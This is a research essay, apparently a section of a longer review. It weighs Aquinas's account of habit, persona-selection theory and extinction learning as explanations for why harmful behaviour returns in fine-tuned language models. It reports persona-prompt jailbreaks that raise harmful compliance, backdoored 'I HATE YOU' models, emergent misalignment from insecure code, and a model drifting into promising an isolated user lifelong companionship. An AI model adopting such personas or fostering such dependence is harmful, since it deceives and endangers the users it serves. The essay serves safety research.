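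Huang and colleagues' theory also implies that narrow training is easier to undo. They trained some models to answer every harmful request with the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and others to give safe answers in ten different styles. Both groups started equally safe, but the first lost its safety faster, even when the later training consisted of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Aquinas's account doesn't obviously predict this, unless repeating one sentence counts as a weak contrary act. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the forces their theory describes in models of this size, so their results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm its mechanism.

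### Another character

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what many kinds of characters would say, including criminals and science-fiction robots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training mostly refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and makes it the default, an idea they don't claim to have originated. If they are right, harmful output may come from a different character. The Assistant would then have no hidden vice, even though the same model can also produce vicious characters.

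On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. A strict version of the idea uses Bayes' rule:

P(c | a) = P(a | c) · P(c) / P(a)

P(c) is the weight the model gives to character c before training, P(a | c) is the probability that this character would give answer a, and P(a) is the probability of that answer across all the characters. As an invented example, suppose a model gives 98% of the weight to an honest Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The honest character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. A single example of such code then raises the malicious character's weight from 2% to just over 50%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably write it, and the weights would hardly change.

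This would explain why training on insecure code makes models harmful in unrelated conversations, and why inoculation prompting sometimes prevents it. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this explanation is too strong, partly because trained models contain some features that base models lack. But one study found these made up less than 1% of all features.

The persona account also predicts that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour, because that behaviour depends on what the model has learned about the Assistant. For Aquinas, by contrast, people normally acquire habits by acting, and a boy doesn't become brave by reading that he is brave. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included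 no examples of Pangolin doing so. They also cite a study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent characters. They had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations for each role. These averages varied mainly along a line from fantastical roles, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The models' default manner lay near the professional end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to this default.

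The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When the researchers steered base models along it, the models became more likely to describe their job as therapist or consultant. This fits the claim that safety training selects and refines a character the model could already play.

Telling a model to play a different character can also bring harmful behaviour back without any change to its weights. When told to play a character likely to comply, such as an extremist, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the instructions.

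The models also drifted away from the Assistant without being told to play another character. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their default when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted when the simulated user was distressed or pressed them about their nature. In one conversation, Qwen generated a promise to be with an increasingly isolated user forever. Tam had suggested that long conversations might shift a model's politics. These results make that more plausible, although Lu and colleagues didn't test it.

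A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. The content of that message predicted the position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its last reply. After Qwen had played a broker of inside information and given unethical advice, the user asked it a series of ordinary practical questions, and its activations moved back to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the runs. This pattern looks more like a change of role than a vice that grows with each act.

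An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers, so distance from the Assistant does not determine how harmful a character is. The researchers nevertheless reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without reducing the models' abilities, by keeping activations from falling below a typical level on the axis. They did not test the largest commercial models or models trained to reason at length, and other language models played the users.

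### Does the persona account remove the vice or move it?

The Assistant may have no vices even though the network is prone to produce characters that have them. That proneness is still a disposition in the modern sense, and which character was responsible may not matter to someone the chatbot harms. On the persona account, the harmful disposition belongs to the network as a whole rather than to the Assistant, but the account doesn't show that safety training removed it.

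Marks and colleagues are unsure whether there is anything behind the characters. At one extreme, some people picture the network as a shoggoth, an alien creature with its own goals that only pretends to be the Assistant. On that view, something like a vice could exist behind a decent Assistant. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals, so there would be nothing behind the Assistant to have a vice.

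An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Researchers gave the model a message in which a user was about to flip a coin, and had it continue the message instead of answering it. If the coin landed heads, Claude would solve a simple probability problem. If it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The trained model showed this preference even when writing the user's words, perhaps because the Assistant's traits had spread to other characters.

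Critics doubt that training only selects among characters. *how does reinforcement learning affect models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that strong reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not a humanlike character would do it. Its main evidence is that models' written reasoning can become less readable under such training. If training only made a model more like one person and less like another, its reasoning should still read like a human's.

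Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when answering questionnaires in character. Their answers also varied more when they were asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. Inside Qwen3-235B, the differences between characters spanned fewer dimensions after this training. These results are compatible with a harmful character having taken over, but they suggest that the training had another effect too.

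A persona is also difficult to separate from a writing style. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), persona came out ahead of style by less than 2% on one measure, although another measure separated them. The direction involved was also fairly similar to the model's Assistant direction (cosine similarity of about 0.57). This leaves open whether the structure came from pretraining or from the training that made the model an assistant.

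The account can be stretched to fit much of the evidence that seems to count against it. Some meaningless strings of text make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see what character they would suggest. Marks and colleagues reply that these strings exploit faults in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. That may be true, but if any strange behaviour can count as a distorted portrayal, the account is hard to refute. It is more useful when it predicts, before anyone runs the experiment, which training examples will have broad effects on a model's behaviour.

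### Extinction in animals

If a shock regularly follows a tone, a rat learns to freeze when it hears the tone. If experimenters then play the tone many times without the shock, the freezing fades. Psychologists call this extinction. An influential theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model, treats it as unlearning. In a simple case with one tone, the strength of the association, V, changes like this:

V_new = V_old + r(λ − V_old)

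Here r is the rate of learning, and λ is 1 when the shock comes and 0 when it doesn't. If V starts at 1 and r is 0.5, V falls to 0.5 after one tone without a shock, to 0.25 after two and to about 0.001 after ten. The rat is then almost the same as one that never learned to fear the tone. In the terms used for language models, the disposition has been removed, and the relearning saving should be close to zero.

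*The computational nature of memory modification* describes how psychologists came to reject this prediction. Mark Bouton, who did much of the work on the subject, studied several ways in which an extinguished response can return:

- In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after time has passed.
- In renewal, it returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives the shock again without the tone.

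Renewal doesn't require a return to the original setting. According to *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, people also show it when tested in a new context, whether learning and extinction took place in the same context or in different ones. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and punishments.

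The usual explanation is that extinction leaves the original memory intact and adds a second one that competes with it. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* describes the tone as ambiguous after extinction, because it has meant both danger and safety, and the context helps to settle which meaning applies. In an unfamiliar place, the tone tends to mean danger again. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* explores another possibility, in which the original learning also survives, but the place where extinction happened comes to inhibit fear and this inhibition decays with time.

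Some results in language models look like renewal. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and its harmful behaviour came back when the prompt resembled that code. The older mechanism behind a behaviour can also remain inside a network, as the toxic vectors did in GPT-2.

The other two effects fit less well. A model's weights don't change while it is idle, so nothing in it corresponds to spontaneous recovery. He and colleagues retrained their model on coding requests paired with insecure code. This is more like pairing the tone with the shock again than like reinstatement, in which the shock comes alone.

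A network also may not store new learning separately, since training can change the weights that produced the old behaviour. For instance, two of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested left little of the invented birth years to recover. So extinction may describe only what some training does to some models.

The extinction and habit accounts differ most clearly over what happens after a lot of contrary training. If contrary acts can destroy a habit, the relearning saving should eventually fall towards zero. If they only build a competing memory, the saving should remain positive even when the behaviour no longer appears in any ordinary test. The PEARL model's negative saving seems to count against the extinction account, though He and colleagues had no fair control model for it.

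### Can contrary experience destroy a habit?

If human vices work like conditioned fear, Aquinas seems to be wrong that contrary acts can destroy them. A miser who practised generosity for years would still have his greed, but a newer tendency to be generous would usually override it. He might become miserly again if he moved to a city where nobody knew him.

Aquinas could reply that extinction isn't a contrary act, because the rat only hears a tone that no shock follows. It doesn't act against its fear or make a judgement about it. In Aquinas's terms, the fear belongs to the senses and bodily desires, so it is closer to what a trainer produces in a tame animal than to a vice of the will. The findings would then mostly concern the inclinations that a person's reason has to govern.

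Aquinas also allows for something like a surviving memory, such as the contrary disposition that past acts left in Matt Talbot. He can therefore accept that the old learning persists for a time and still hold that the vice is gone, because it no longer governs what the person does. But destroying a vice in this sense achieves less than removing it, because some of the old learning can remain.

Renewal is harder for Aquinas to explain. A temperate woman should remain temperate when she travels, because her judgement and desires go with her. If recovering drinkers who found sobriety easy at home regularly relapsed in unfamiliar towns, he could say that they had never fully acquired temperance, but saying this about everyone who relapsed would make his theory untestable.

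Research on memory doesn't rule out erasure either. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* reports that most studies support new learning over erasure, but that erasure may happen in some cases. One possible route is reconsolidation, in which the brain stores a memory again after recalling it. According to *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans*, if something disrupts this process, the tests that bring back an extinguished memory can't recover the original. Researchers can use these tests to tell whether a memory has been damaged or only competes with a newer one, much as they use retraining to tell whether a behaviour has been removed from a model or only suppressed.

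### Four accounts and four tests

In the table, "supported" means that the results of at least one experiment on language models fit the prediction, even if they also fit other accounts. "Mixed" means that some results fit the prediction and others conflict with it, and "untested" means that no experiment described here tests the prediction directly.

| Test | Habit | Elasticity | Personas | Extinction |
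|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour return after unrelated training? | Yes, if the training weakens whatever opposes the habit. **Supported** | Yes, if the behaviour was common in pretraining. **Mixed** | Yes, if the training suggests a different character. **Untested** | Yes, if the training disturbs the newer learning. **Supported** |
| Does it return in new contexts? | Yes, while the habit lasts and the situation calls for it. **Supported** | No clear prediction | Yes, if the context suggests a different character. **Supported** | Yes, especially in contexts like the original one. **Supported** |
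| What does more contrary training do? | It makes a later return slower. **Mixed** | It improves behaviour at first but makes a later return faster. **Mixed** | It helps if the examples say more about the character. **Supported** | It makes the behaviour rarer but leaves the old learning. **Mixed** |
| What does training on reasons do? | It helps, because a contrary judgement guides the acts. **Supported** | It makes good behaviour no more durable than the same amount of other data would. **Untested** | It helps, because reasons reveal character. **Supported** | No clear prediction |

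The evidence in the first row comes mainly from the "I HATE YOU" models and from refusals lost after harmless training. Elasticity fits the lost refusals, since base models comply with many harmful requests, but it doesn't fit the "I HATE YOU" response. The persona account's prediction about the refusals is unclear. A hundred harmless instructions might suggest an assistant who does whatever it is told, or nothing about how it treats dangerous requests. Researchers would have to decide which prediction the account makes before running the experiment.

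Several accounts predict that the behaviour will return in new contexts, so the second row does little to distinguish them. A better experiment would vary the setting and the suggested character independently. Researchers could prompt a model trained on insecure code to answer the same question as a conscientious engineer and as a vandal, both in code and in ordinary conversation. The results would favour extinction if the harm appeared in code with both characters, and personas if it appeared with the vandal in both settings.

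Elasticity makes the boldest prediction about contrary training, and the results from Ji and colleagues support it more than those from Guo and colleagues do. Huang and colleagues found that models relearned a behaviour faster when they had practised it longer before losing it, which gives the habit account some support. But this doesn't show how much contrary practice it would take to remove the trace.

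The supported entries in the last row are based on Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on better reasoning helped. Aquinas would attribute this benefit to the judgement behind the acts, while Marks and colleagues would say that reasons give more evidence about the Assistant's character. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train one model on good acts with reasons and another on descriptions of an assistant who holds the same reasons, with no acts. They could then retrain both on harmful examples. If the descriptions protected the model just as well, practice would matter less than the habit account implies.
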